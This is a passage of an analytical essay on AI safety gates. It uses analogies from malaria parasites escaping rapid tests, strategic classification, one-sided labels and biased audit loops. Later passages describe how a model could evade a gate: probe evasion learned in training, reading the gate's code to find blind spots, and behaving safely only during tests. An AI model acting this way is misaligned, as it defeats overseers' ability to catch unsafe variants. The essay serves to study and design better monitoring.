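Most rapid tests for malaria caused by the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* detect a protein called HRP2 in the patient's blood. The parasite can survive without this protein, and some parasites have lost the *hrp2* gene that produces it. The tests usually miss these parasites, but sometimes detect them by reacting to a similar protein, HRP3. Parasites that have also lost the *hrp3* gene are therefore harder to detect.

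*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities in regions along Ethiopia's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. Each person took two rapid tests. Both were designed to detect HRP2, and one also detected LDH, an enzyme that parasites produce whether or not they have *hrp2*. Of 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum*, 361 had a positive LDH result but no HRP2 on either test. That result can have causes other than a missing *hrp2* gene, so Feleke and colleagues tested a subset of samples for the gene. They estimated that tests relying on HRP2 would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of *hrp2* deletions. The figure was 14.9% in Tigray, 11.5% in Amhara and 1.1% in Gambella.

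The parasites' DNA showed signs of recent selection. When a mutation spreads quickly, long stretches of neighboring DNA spread with it, because sexual reproduction hasn't had time to mix them with DNA from other parasites. Parasites without *hrp2* were nearly identical across the 28,000 neighboring bases that Feleke and colleagues analyzed. Around intact copies of the gene, the similarity broke down over a short distance. Deletions of *hrp3* didn't show this pattern and seem to be older, with several separate origins. This contrast supports the view that testing drove the spread of *hrp2* deletions, since losing *hrp2* does much more to hide a parasite from the test than losing *hrp3* alone.

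The deletion probably arose before testing began to select for it. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found parasites without these genes in samples taken before HRP2 tests were widely used. Ethiopia therefore resembles the three-type worked example, in which some members are in the blind spot from the first round and selection changes how common they are.

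Parasites that have lost *hrp2* are also more likely to have lost *hrp3*. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports that in surveys of African patients with symptoms, 41% of samples without *hrp2* also lacked *hrp3*, compared with 5% of samples that still had *hrp2*. HRP3 works as an accidental backup for the test, but it is often absent from parasites without *hrp2*, which are the ones that need the backup to be detected.

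### What speeds selection and what slows it

Watson, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, simulated how parasites with and without the *hrp2* gene pass between people and mosquitoes. Selection for the deletion was strongest where malaria was uncommon and many patients sought treatment. Some simulations began with the deletion in 8% of parasites, fewer than 25% of children infected and more than 30% of clinical cases seeking treatment. In those simulations, the share of infections caused only by parasites without *hrp2* reached 20% in less than five years.

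Low prevalence favors parasites without *hrp2* because people in places with a lot of malaria often carry several strains at once. A single ordinary strain can make the test positive, and treatment then clears the strain without *hrp2* too, so that strain benefits fully only when it infects someone alone. Frequent exposure also builds immunity, so more infections cause no symptoms and people don't seek a test. A high treatment rate speeds selection because the survival of more infections then depends on the test result.

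Fevers that malaria didn't cause also speed it up, because they bring in for testing people who carry malaria parasites without being ill from them. Doctors then clear the ordinary parasites that the test detects and leave the ones it misses.

Selection for parasites that the test misses slows when clinics also diagnose malaria by microscope, or when doctors treat patients despite a negative test. Poor drugs and shortages also slow it, because more of the parasites that the test can detect survive. Some failures of care therefore help keep the test effective, and following its results faithfully adds to the selection.

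Selection is also slower if the deletion reduces a parasite's fitness, meaning its ability to spread. In the 2017 model, the deletion quickly disappeared if parasites without *hrp2* had less than 90% of the fitness of ordinary ones. The 2025 model estimated their relative fitness at 96.4%, using repeated surveys in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Each day, they contribute 3.6% less to new infections than ordinary parasites do, but they can still spread because escaping treatment more than makes up for this.

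The evidence for the model is uneven. In 2017 Watson and colleagues fitted it to a national survey of the Democratic Republic of Congo and estimated that 6% of parasites had lost *hrp2* before rapid tests arrived. In the survey, deletions were more common where malaria was rarer, and the model reproduced this pattern only when it included selection from testing. But the survey mostly sampled people without symptoms. According to the 2025 paper, a later study with better methods found no deletions in patients with symptoms from the same regions. Evidence from the Horn of Africa supports the model better, because parasites without the gene clearly cause illness there.

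The 2025 paper ran 43,740 simulations and again found that prevalence was the most important factor, with notably stronger selection where fewer than 20% of children are infected. It also estimated how long each region, if it relied on HRP2 tests, would take to go from missing 1% of clinical cases to missing 5%, the level at which the World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to switch tests. In 73 of 106 countries, at least one region would reach 5% within 20 years. The parts of Central and West Africa with the most malaria would take more than 40 years.

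Estimates for single regions are much less certain. In Yobe, Nigeria, prevalence estimates for 2020 range from 10% to 40%, which is enough to change the region's estimate from more than 20 years to less than six. Where malaria is very rare, so few people carry a given strain that it can die out by chance even if selection favors it.

Testing can't explain every case. In Peru, parasites without *hrp2* emerged in places that had never relied on HRP2 tests, so the deletion may have some other advantage there.

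### After a country changes its test

According to the 2025 paper, surveys had found deletions of *hrp2* or *hrp3* in 40 of 47 countries, and three countries had switched to other tests. *Low frequency of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2/3 deletions from symptomatic infections*, a study from Kenya, reports that Eritrea and Ethiopia switched to tests that detect LDH. Alternatives were hard to obtain until recently. In April 2026, WHO announced the approval of three rapid tests for countries affected by the deletions (*A significant milestone in the fight against malaria*, 2026). These tests detect a form of LDH that the parasite can't easily do without (The Namibian, *WHO approves first malaria treatment for newborns*).

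Eritrea withdrew its HRP2 tests in 2016, after parasites lacking both the *hrp2* and *hrp3* genes were found in 81% of samples at one hospital and 42% at another. Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*, surveyed the country again in 2019. Only 7.6% of samples lacked both genes, and 9.4% lacked *hrp2*. However, the two hospitals from 2016 had too few patients to provide any samples, so the new figures come from other places. In the Gash Barka zone, which has an earlier figure, the share without *hrp2* fell from 10.8% in 2013–2014 to 6.4% in 2019. This is a much smaller decline than the hospital figures would suggest, and differences in sampling or laboratory methods could explain some of it.

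Chaudhry, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the epidemiology of malaria and spread of HRP2-negative Plasmodium falciparum*, simulated a switch away from HRP2 tests in a village of 400 people. If the village kept its HRP2 test, nearly all its parasites lacked the protein within 20 years. If half the patients with symptoms sought testing and the village switched once the test missed 25% of cases among them, the strain without HRP2 died out in 35% to 55% of simulations, depending on how common malaria was. If the village waited until the test missed 75%, the strain died out in only 1% to 11%.

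The new test restored correct diagnosis, but malaria often remained more common than before the hidden strain arrived. The simulation assumes that losing *hrp2* doesn't harm the parasite, so switching tests removes the hidden strain's advantage without putting it at a disadvantage. If the 3.6% estimate of that harm is right, the strain should decline after a switch, though perhaps slowly. Replacing a safety gate likewise doesn't undo the old gate's effect on the population. Variants the old gate missed may persist unless the new gate catches them or their flaw puts them at a disadvantage.

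### How far the comparison extends to AI models

A gate on AI models could select more strongly than tests do in either disease. Many infected people are never tested, and doctors treat some patients whatever the result. In an automated loop like Scrivens's, every variant goes through the gate and the gate's decision is final. The equivalent in the malaria model would be every infected person taking the test and every doctor following the result.

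Mixed infections may also have a counterpart. If most early variants have several flaws, a gate that rejects a variant for a flaw it can detect also removes that variant's hidden flaws. As detectable flaws become rarer, hidden flaws more often occur alone, and the variants that have them pass. The gate might then favor hidden flaws most strongly once the population looks fairly clean. This is an inference from malaria, and nobody has measured it in AI models.

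The spread into BD counties has a closer parallel in a developer building on another organization's model, who inherits any flaw that organization's gate missed. The developer's own gate may catch the flaw, but it will keep recurring as long as new models come from the same source.

The tests stayed the same until people replaced them, so these cases provide little evidence about gates that learn from their own decisions. Retraining on routine results would not have helped the Swedish laboratories, because the missed infections would have entered the data as healthy samples.

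The deletions in the bacteria and parasites arose by chance and spread through selection, without any planning. A language model that proposes changes to its own code might read the gate's code, or work out from past rejections what to avoid. It could then find a blind spot much faster than random mutation would, but the medical cases don't show how much faster.

Inheritance is also much better understood in microbes than in AI models. A bacterium that has lost part of its plasmid passes the loss to its descendants, and a laboratory can identify it by sequencing. Herrmann and colleagues could therefore trace cases in several countries to one clone. Behavior that AI models learn in training is harder to trace because two models can acquire the same bad behavior separately from similar training data. An auditor who finds it in both can't conclude that one inherited it from the other.

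## Find out whether candidates are adapting to the gate

A developer who knows what a gate measures can change a variant until it passes, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Strategic classification is the theory of what happens when candidates respond to a rule in this way.

### Best responses and equilibrium

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with how well a child does at school, so in theory a school could use it to choose students. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

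They model the problem as a game. The owner of the classifier moves first and publishes a rule. The candidate sees the rule and may then change the features it measures, at a cost that both sides know. The change affects only the features and leaves the true answer as it was. Suppose that passing is worth *v*, that *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of moving from features *x* to *x*′, and that *f*(*x*′) is 1 if the rule accepts *x*′ and 0 if it doesn't. The candidate chooses the *x*′ that maximizes

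*v* × *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′).

This choice is the candidate's best response. A candidate who already passes changes nothing. One who fails makes the lowest-cost change needed to pass, but only if it costs less than *v*.

The owner wants the rule that is most accurate on the population that results after candidates respond to it. In performative prediction, this rule is called performatively optimal. In economics, the rule and the candidates' responses form a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the equilibrium of a game in which one side commits first.

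When the candidate is an AI model, the developer usually makes the choice and pays for it, in staff time, computing or lost capability.

### A threshold of 70

Suppose a gate scores variants from 0 to 100 and accepts those that score at least 70. Each extra point takes the developer one unit of effort, and passing is worth 10 units, so a developer will add at most 10 points. The extra points don't make the variant safer. The numbers below are invented and assume that 100 of 1,000 variants are unsafe.

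| Original score | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 20 | 60 |
| 60–69 | 20 | 30 |
| 70–79 | 200 | 8 |
| 80 and above | 660 | 2 |

If nobody adapts, the gate accepts 860 safe variants and 10 unsafe ones, so its catch rate is 90%. If developers adapt, every variant scoring in the 60s moves up to exactly 70. The gate then accepts 880 safe variants and 40 unsafe ones, and its catch rate falls to 60%.

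The owner can respond by raising the threshold to 80. Variants that started at 70 or above can still reach it, but those that started lower can't, so the gate again accepts 860 safe variants and 10 unsafe ones. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a classifier scores candidates by a weighted sum of their features, raising the threshold by the largest gain candidates can achieve reproduces the original decisions exactly.

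However, the 200 safe variants that started with scores in the 70s used to pass without effort, and their developers must now raise those scores by up to 10 points. The higher threshold works only if these developers game the gate too. If they don't, perhaps because they haven't heard about the change, the gate rejects 200 more safe variants to stop eight more unsafe ones.

### The cost to safe candidates

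Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the minimum cost of passing, averaged over all deserving candidates, including those who would find that cost too high. If the safe variants in the table's three lower bands have average scores of 55, 65 and 75, the burden per safe variant is 0.44 units with a threshold of 70 and 2 units with a threshold of 80.

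Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule that copes with adaptation better than the ordinary best threshold also imposes a higher burden. The Stackelberg threshold is the most accurate and the most burdensome of the thresholds worth considering, and an owner may prefer one between 70 and 80. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold gradually if candidates need time to learn how to game it. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

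The burden can also differ between groups. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under a simple model of how hard it is to raise a score, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The gap also widens if both groups have the same scores but one finds it harder to gain each point. A safety gate would likewise place a larger burden on safe variants that scored lower for reasons unrelated to safety, such as reporting their own small errors.

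This burden can matter even to an owner who worries mainly about false accepts, because money spent on raising scores can't be spent on making models safer. If the developers of safe variants put less effort into the score than others do, fewer safe variants pass, and unsafe ones make up a larger share of the next round's parents.

### Gaming and improvement

So far the extra points have had no effect on safety, but in practice some of them might. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could raise its test score and make it refuse more such requests in use. Adaptation is gaming if it changes the score but not the true outcome, and improvement if it changes both.

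Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, measure the improvement a classifier causes as the average true outcome after candidates respond to it, minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if the result is positive and gaming otherwise. Because this is an average, a gate can encourage improvement overall while some developers game it.

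Their example is a company that favors job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may be more likely to contribute. In both cases, contributions and skill are correlated in the company's data. But if people start contributing more because of the hiring rule, their skill rises only in the first case.

Gates on AI models raise the same problem. Suppose a developer's records show that models which report their own mistakes do less harm. Training a model to report more might make it more careful, or it might just produce more reports. The records can't settle this if the earlier models weren't trained this way. To help find out, the developer could train a random subset of similar variants to report more, then measure harm in all the variants by a method that doesn't rely on the reports.

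Miller and colleagues prove that designing a gate to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge of this kind. If a procedure could always find a classifier that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists, anyone who knew which variables are directly linked could use it to identify the cause in each linked pair, with one call per pair. Observational data generally can't determine this, so the procedure must get causal information from somewhere else. Experiments can supply that information, so the proof doesn't show that the task is impossible.

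A gate doesn't have to score only features that cause safety. It can measure a symptom and still encourage improvement if the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause as well. A broad set of tests might work like this, if making a model safe is easier than tuning it to every test separately.

Costs raise a similar problem. The proof by Milli and colleagues assumes that a change costs more the more it raises a candidate's true quality, and nothing if it doesn't raise it. Miller and colleagues show that estimating such a cost function from data also requires knowing what causes what.

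More recent work tries to allow for both kinds of adaptation. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) proposes a learning algorithm that accounts for changes in the features and the resulting changes in the outcome. Shrivastava and colleagues show that if some adaptation is improvement, the best threshold on a single score lies between the one that ignores adaptation and the one that treats it all as gaming (from 70 to 80 in the example). They also show that the threshold that treats all adaptation as gaming makes no more errors on average than the one that ignores it, so it is the better of the two for an owner who can't estimate how much improvement to expect. This result counts false accepts and wrongful rejections equally, and an owner who minds false accepts more has a further reason to choose the higher threshold.

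They tested their method on several datasets with simulated responses. On US census income data, an ordinary classifier led 4,091 people to change their features, of whom 1,330 improved. A classifier built to resist gaming led only 794 to change, of whom 725 improved. The new method led 2,640 to change, of whom 2,310 improved. Its error rate was 6.4%, compared with 40.6% for the ordinary classifier and 19.5% for the one built to resist gaming. But the simulation assumes that features predict outcomes in the same way after people deliberately change them. Miller and colleagues say this assumption needs causal evidence, so the results don't show that the method can tell improvement from gaming.

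### Repeated gates

If candidates face a gate only once, they choose the easiest way to pass, which is often gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, find that honest effort can be worthwhile when candidates face a series of gates. In their model, higher levels bring larger rewards, and a candidate moves up a level after a good result, stays put after an unclear one and moves down after a bad one.

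Improvement costs *c*⁺ per unit, and a fraction γ of it lasts until the next test. Candidates value a reward or saving at the next test at a fraction β of what it would be worth now. A unit of improvement saves them γ*c*⁺ at the next test, which is worth βγ*c*⁺ now, so its effective cost is (1 − βγ)*c*⁺. Gaming costs *c*⁻ each time, and none of its effect lasts until the next test. If *c*⁻ is less than (1 − βγ)*c*⁺, no sequence of thresholds will make candidates choose improvement.

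With β and γ both at 0.8, for example, the effective cost of improvement is 36% of its nominal cost. Improvement with a nominal cost of 0.8 has an effective cost of 0.29, so it can compete with gaming at 0.4, but at a nominal cost of 1.5 its effective cost is 0.54 and it can't compete.

Safety gates judge the descendants of variants they approved earlier, so improvement can carry over from round to round, but gaming may carry over too. If the gate uses the same questions every round, a variant tuned to those questions passes the tuning on to its descendants. If gaming lasts as long as improvement, the effective effort each requires shrinks by the same factor, and improvement loses its long-run advantage. Changing the questions between rounds could restore some of that advantage.

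The design is also sensitive to errors about the candidates. In one simulation, the best design had six levels and led to no gaming. When the owner overestimated by 10% how much improvement lasts, all the simulated candidates ended up gaming and the owner lost 82% of the design's value. Underestimating the cost of improvement by 30% led to 99% gaming, but only a 15% loss of value. Overestimating the cost of gaming by 30% led to no gaming and a 12% loss. Huang and colleagues recommend erring towards assuming that improvement costs more and lasts less well than it seems to. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, likewise looks for targets that people can reach, to get the most improvement.

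Candidates' behavior is also harder to interpret when they face the gate repeatedly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) considers candidates who return repeatedly and care about later rounds. They may not choose their best response to the current round's rule, because their choice can also influence later rules.

### Randomized gates

An owner could also pick the classifier at random for each candidate. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that the owner does better by revealing the chosen classifier before the candidate responds. If candidates know only the odds of each classifier, the owner's errors beyond those of the best fixed classifier may grow in proportion to the number of candidates. These excess errors can grow more slowly if the owner reveals the choice.

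When some classifier in the family would make no errors, randomizing can reduce mistakes over a short sequence of candidates. But Hutton and colleagues prove that, over a long enough sequence, randomizing can't get below a lower limit on mistakes that already applied to deterministic methods. When no classifier is perfect, their method achieves the best growth rate possible even for candidates who don't adapt.

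Their simplest method occasionally accepts everyone. Candidates who are certain to pass have no reason to change anything, so the owner sees their real features. The owner of a safety gate can't release every variant just to learn about it, but might get a similar view from trial rounds in which scores affect no decision. The method also relies on the true answer being revealed after every decision, and the owner of a safety gate rarely learns it for rejected variants.

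The method also requires a list of every change each candidate could make. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without such a list, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of classifiers under consideration.

### Signs of adaptation in the scores

If candidates respond perfectly, their scores should pile up at the threshold and leave a gap below it. In the example, 50 variants move to exactly the threshold of 70, and none remain in the 60s.

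Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that the distribution of real scores often doesn't jump at the cutoff. In 2003, US lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for prime-rate loans, but the distribution of scores was smooth there. The distribution of scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, because teachers who graded the exams were moving students just over it. The jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012, although students still had strong reasons to pass.

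A field experiment in Kenya helps explain the smooth distributions. Researchers built an app that rewarded participants if it predicted that they had a high income. Participants who knew the exact rule mostly changed their behavior in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't know the rule often changed their behavior in the wrong direction.

A pile-up is therefore good evidence that someone knows the rule and can control the score closely, but a smooth distribution doesn't rule out adaptation. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each candidate responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. They show that, within a broad class of models, assuming that candidates respond perfectly leads to the highest threshold and the greatest social burden. So a threshold of 80 may be too high if developers adapt imperfectly.

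When a gate judges model variants, inheritance can produce a gap below the threshold without any adaptation, because survivors all score above the threshold and their descendants tend to as well. But a gate that only checks whether a score exceeds 70 doesn't favor 71 over 91, so if scores just above the threshold become more common relative to much higher ones, adaptation is a likelier explanation. Moving the threshold can provide stronger evidence. If the owner raises it from 70 to 75 and new variants start to cluster just above 75 instead, something is responding to the gate.

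Even this wouldn't show that developers are gaming the gate, because a developer who is genuinely making a model safer may also stop as soon as it passes.

### When the costs are unknown

Raising the threshold by 10 points works because every candidate can gain the same amount. Suppose instead that developers of unsafe variants can add 20 points and developers of safe ones only 5. A threshold of 80 then admits the 40 unsafe variants that started at 60 or above, and the catch rate returns to 60%. If scores are spread evenly within each band, the gate also rejects about 140 safe variants, compared with 40 before anyone adapted.

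Hardt and colleagues tested how much it matters if an owner misjudges how hard features are to change, using 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They gave 15 features, such as the number of links and followers, rough scores for how hard each is for a spammer to change. They then trained a classifier on one set of scores and simulated spammers who responded according to another. The classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little. This suggests that an owner can tolerate some error in the scores, but Hardt and colleagues chose both sets, and no real spammers responded.

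Hardt and colleagues' efficient method also relies on a cost function in which the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this "a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". Hardt and colleagues prove that without it, even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule is hard to find.

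*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) describes an approach for an owner who knows neither the candidates' original features nor how hard it is for them to change those features. The owner learns from how candidates respond over many rounds. This suits a gate that judges many similar candidates, but it is less useful for a developer who releases a few models a year, each with different abilities from the last.

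### Who adapts to a gate on AI models

A developer who tunes models toward a known test most closely resembles the candidate in the theory. The gate's owner can ask how many variants the developer tried before one passed, and what changed between attempts. The owner can also check whether gains on the known test carry over to questions the developer hasn't seen. Anthropic makes this comparison possible by testing remedies on a separate evaluation. The owner may be able to roughly estimate the cost of adapting from staff time and computing bills, but it varies between teams and falls as a team learns what passes the gate.

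If a gate's scores influence rewards or the choice of training data, training can adapt a model to the gate even if nobody intends it to. Training doesn't weigh the benefit of passing against the effort of adapting, but limits on how far the model can change play a similar role. One such limit is a penalty, set by the developer, for moving away from the model's starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe experiments in which a tight enough limit prevented models from learning to evade a probe. But nobody knows in advance how much a given change in the weights will raise a model's score on the gate, and the amount may differ for a more capable model.

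An owner with access to the training records can check which scores influenced the training. The owner can also plot the gate's score across checkpoints next to a safety measure that played no part in training. If the gate's score climbs while the other measure stays flat, the model is probably learning to pass the gate without becoming safer. An owner outside the developer's organization may not have access to either the training records or the checkpoint scores.

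The model itself might also respond to the gate. Developers report that models sometimes recognize when they are being tested, though this doesn't imply that they behave differently because of it. If a model did behave more safely only during tests, the theory's assumption about the effort needed to raise a score could fail completely. Behaving well for the length of a test may take almost no effort, so the model could potentially raise its score from the bottom of the scale to the top. Raising the threshold would then not restore the original decisions.

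The scores also wouldn't necessarily pile up at the threshold, since nothing would make such a model stop at 70. The owner would have to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the model was responding to the gate. Ofria's digital organisms came to behave differently in the test environment through random mutation and selection alone.

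## Account for the labels that rejected variants never get

Nobody uses a rejected variant, so an owner can't compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in use. Because the labels are one-sided, the owner may discover a wrong acceptance when the variant does visible harm, but won't discover a wrong rejection.

### Which mistakes stay hidden

Medicine often has the opposite problem, known as verification bias. Doctors tend to give a definitive test only to patients who seem likely to be ill, so they may discover that a suspicion was wrong but not that they missed a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on this problem to 1983. A safety gate has the same problem if its owner investigates rejected variants and assumes that accepted ones are fine.

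The earlier gate accepts 878 of 1,000 variants, 23 of them unsafe, and rejects 122, 77 of them unsafe. Calculating its catch rate of 77% requires labels for both the accepted and the rejected variants.

| Source of labels | What the owner learns | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use of accepted variants | 855 safe and 23 unsafe among those accepted | 0% to 84% |
| Investigation of rejected variants | 45 safe and 77 unsafe among those rejected | 8% to 100% |

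An owner who learns which variants are unsafe only from use can't tell whether the 122 rejected variants were all unsafe, in which case the gate caught 122 of 145 unsafe variants, or all safe, in which case it caught none of 23.

A gate's owner can find out which case applies by listing where its recent confirmed verdicts came from. A release gate gets most of them from variants in use. A gate in an automated loop may get most of them from staff who investigate rejected variants. Scrivens's robot controllers are an exception, because the oracle can check both accepted and rejected variants.

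Labels from use also contain errors, because a variant whose flaw nobody notices is recorded as safe. A release gate can therefore lack labels for the variants it rejected and have wrong labels for some of those it accepted.

Wrong rejections matter for safety too, because a gate that rejects safe variants more often than blind-spot variants helps the blind-spot variants spread. The owner can't detect this from the outcomes of accepted variants, because those outcomes don't include the safe variants that the gate rejected.

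### Audits that follow earlier discoveries

An owner rarely has time to audit every accepted variant. Choosing which ones to audit by where earlier audits found failures can go wrong, as *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows with a model of police patrols.

In their model, a police force has one officer and two regions, A and B. Each day it sends the officer to a region chosen at random, with probability proportional to the region's recorded incidents. If the officer finds a crime there, that region's count rises by one, while the other region's count stays the same. The aim is to patrol in proportion to crime, so that a region with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the visits.

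Ensign and colleagues represent the records as an urn that contains red balls for A and black balls for B. The force draws a ball to choose the region, puts it back, and adds another of the same color if the officer finds a crime. Suppose the urn holds *n*ᴬ red balls and *n*ᴮ black ones, and a visit finds a crime with probability λᴬ in A and λᴮ in B. The chance that the next new ball is red is

*n*ᴬλᴬ ÷ (*n*ᴬλᴬ + *n*ᴮλᴮ).

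If the crime rates are equal, they cancel, and this chance equals A's current share of the balls. Nothing then pulls the urn back toward an even split. The long-run share is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, A's share will probably settle near 60%, so A will get more patrols forever even though B has just as much crime.

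Unequal rates cause a runaway effect. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B should get 52.4% of visits. Starting from an even split, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls on average. But once its share of the urn reaches 52.4%, it supplies 54.8% of new balls, because the officer goes there more often and finds more crime per visit. B's share keeps rising, and in the limit it gets every visit.

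The limit can take a very long time to reach. If both counts grow at their average rates from an even start, A's count has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B gets 90% of the visits. If B's crime rate is twice A's, a factor of nine is enough. Discarding old records also speeds up the shift, because each new discovery is then a larger share of the total.

Ensign and colleagues simulated the process with drug crime data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had used earlier. They compared the region with the most recorded incidents (609) with the runner-up (379) and with a randomly chosen region (7). Estimates of actual drug use from public health data were much more even, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. In proportion to these estimates, the top region should get 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random region. They ran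 each 1,000-day simulation 1,000 times, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. In both pairings, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the top region.

Residents' crime reports help because they add to the records even where no officer goes. When reports and discoveries had equal weight, the error was smaller but didn't disappear. The formula for the basic urn puts the top region's share at about 60% instead of 56.7%, and 66% instead of 61.0%. This assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, whatever the police do.

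The force can correct for this by discounting discoveries in places it visits more often. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the force drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. New balls then enter the urn in proportion to the true crime rates. To waste less data, the force can instead keep every incident and divide its weight by the chance of a visit to that place, so a discovery in B counts nine times as much as one in A.

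In the simulations, the corrected urn converged to the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, by filtering the data it received. Without the filter, patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to another. With it, they still fluctuated a lot, but around the right values.

A gate's owner can fall into the same loop. Suppose accepted variants include agents that work alone and agents that work in teams, and 10% of each kind are unsafe. If the owner audits 900 solo agents and 100 team agents, they will find about 90 failures in the first group and 10 in the second. Those counts seem to justify a 9:1 split, so the owner uses it for the next audits. Dividing failures by audits gives 10% for both kinds, which removes the reason for the imbalance.

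The correction can't help with a kind of variant that is never audited, since there are no discoveries to reweight. Every kind therefore needs some chance of an audit, however safe its record looks. The correction also assumes that audits find flaws equally well in every kind. If flaws in team agents are harder to spot, the owner will still underestimate how many there are.

### Apple tasting

The theory of one-sided labels uses the example of a learner who is given apples one at a time and either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a safety gate, tasting an apple corresponds to accepting a variant, and a rotten apple corresponds to an unsafe variant.

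In *Apple Tasting* (2023), Raman, Subedi and colleagues work out how the number of mistakes grows over *T* rounds. They first assume that some rule in a known family is always right, and that an adversary picks the cases to cause as many mistakes as possible. The expected number of mistakes under the best strategy then depends on the family of rules: it stays below a constant, grows in proportion to the square root of *T*, or grows in proportion to *T*.

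Suppose exactly one kind of variant is unsafe, but nobody knows which. The learner can accept everything until the unsafe kind turns up and make only one mistake.

Now suppose that exactly one kind is safe. A learner that accepts every new kind makes a mistake on nearly all of them, while one that rejects every new kind may keep rejecting the safe kind without ever finding out that it is safe. The best compromise is to accept unfamiliar variants occasionally at random, and the number of mistakes then grows with the square root of *T*.

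The number grows in proportion to *T* for a threshold on a score that can take any value. However many cases the learner has seen, the adversary can pick a score between the highest one known to be unsafe and the lowest one known to be safe. The same adversary can force mistakes in proportion to *T* even if the learner sees every label, so missing labels don't cause this growth.

Raman and colleagues separate the three rates with a quantity they call the effective width. It is one more than the number of wrong rejections that a learner with every label would have to risk to keep its wrong acceptances below a fixed limit. If the learner needn't risk any, the effective width is 1 and mistakes stay below a constant even with one-sided labels. If it must risk some, but a finite number is enough, mistakes grow with the square root of *T*. If no finite number is enough, mistakes grow in proportion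 to *T*.

When every label is available, only the constant and proportional rates are possible. One-sided labels therefore never make a learnable family unlearnable, but they can make the number of mistakes keep growing where it would otherwise stay constant.

The square root comes from balancing two costs. Suppose a learner with every label would wrongly reject at most *M* variants. With one-sided labels, it accepts each case it would otherwise reject with probability *p*. That adds at most about *pT* wrong acceptances. It also takes 1/*p* tries on average to discover each wrong rejection, which adds about *M*/*p* more mistakes. The total is smallest when

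*p* = √(*M*/*T*), which gives 2√(*MT*) extra mistakes.

With *M* = 1, over 10,000 rounds, the learner accepts 1% of these cases at random and makes about 200 extra mistakes. Over 100 rounds, it accepts 10% of them and makes about 20 extra mistakes.

A constant number of mistakes can also be large. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and variants are safe if they score at least 70, but the learner doesn't know the cutoff. A learner that accepts every variant that might be safe could accept variants scoring 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 69, making 70 mistakes before it finds the cutoff.

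When no rule is always right, Raman and colleagues compare the learner with the best rule in the family. Their method gives every case at least a small chance of acceptance. It then divides each observed error by the chance of observing it, much like the correction for police patrols. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the minimum chance of acceptance is about 1.5%.

### Choosing which candidates to try first

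A gate that receives many variants at once can choose the order in which it judges them. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026), Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami analyze a learner that sees all *n* cases at the start and picks which to judge next. They find that the number of mistakes can follow one of four patterns as *n* increases: it stays constant, grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, grows roughly as the square root of *n*, or grows in proportion to *n*.

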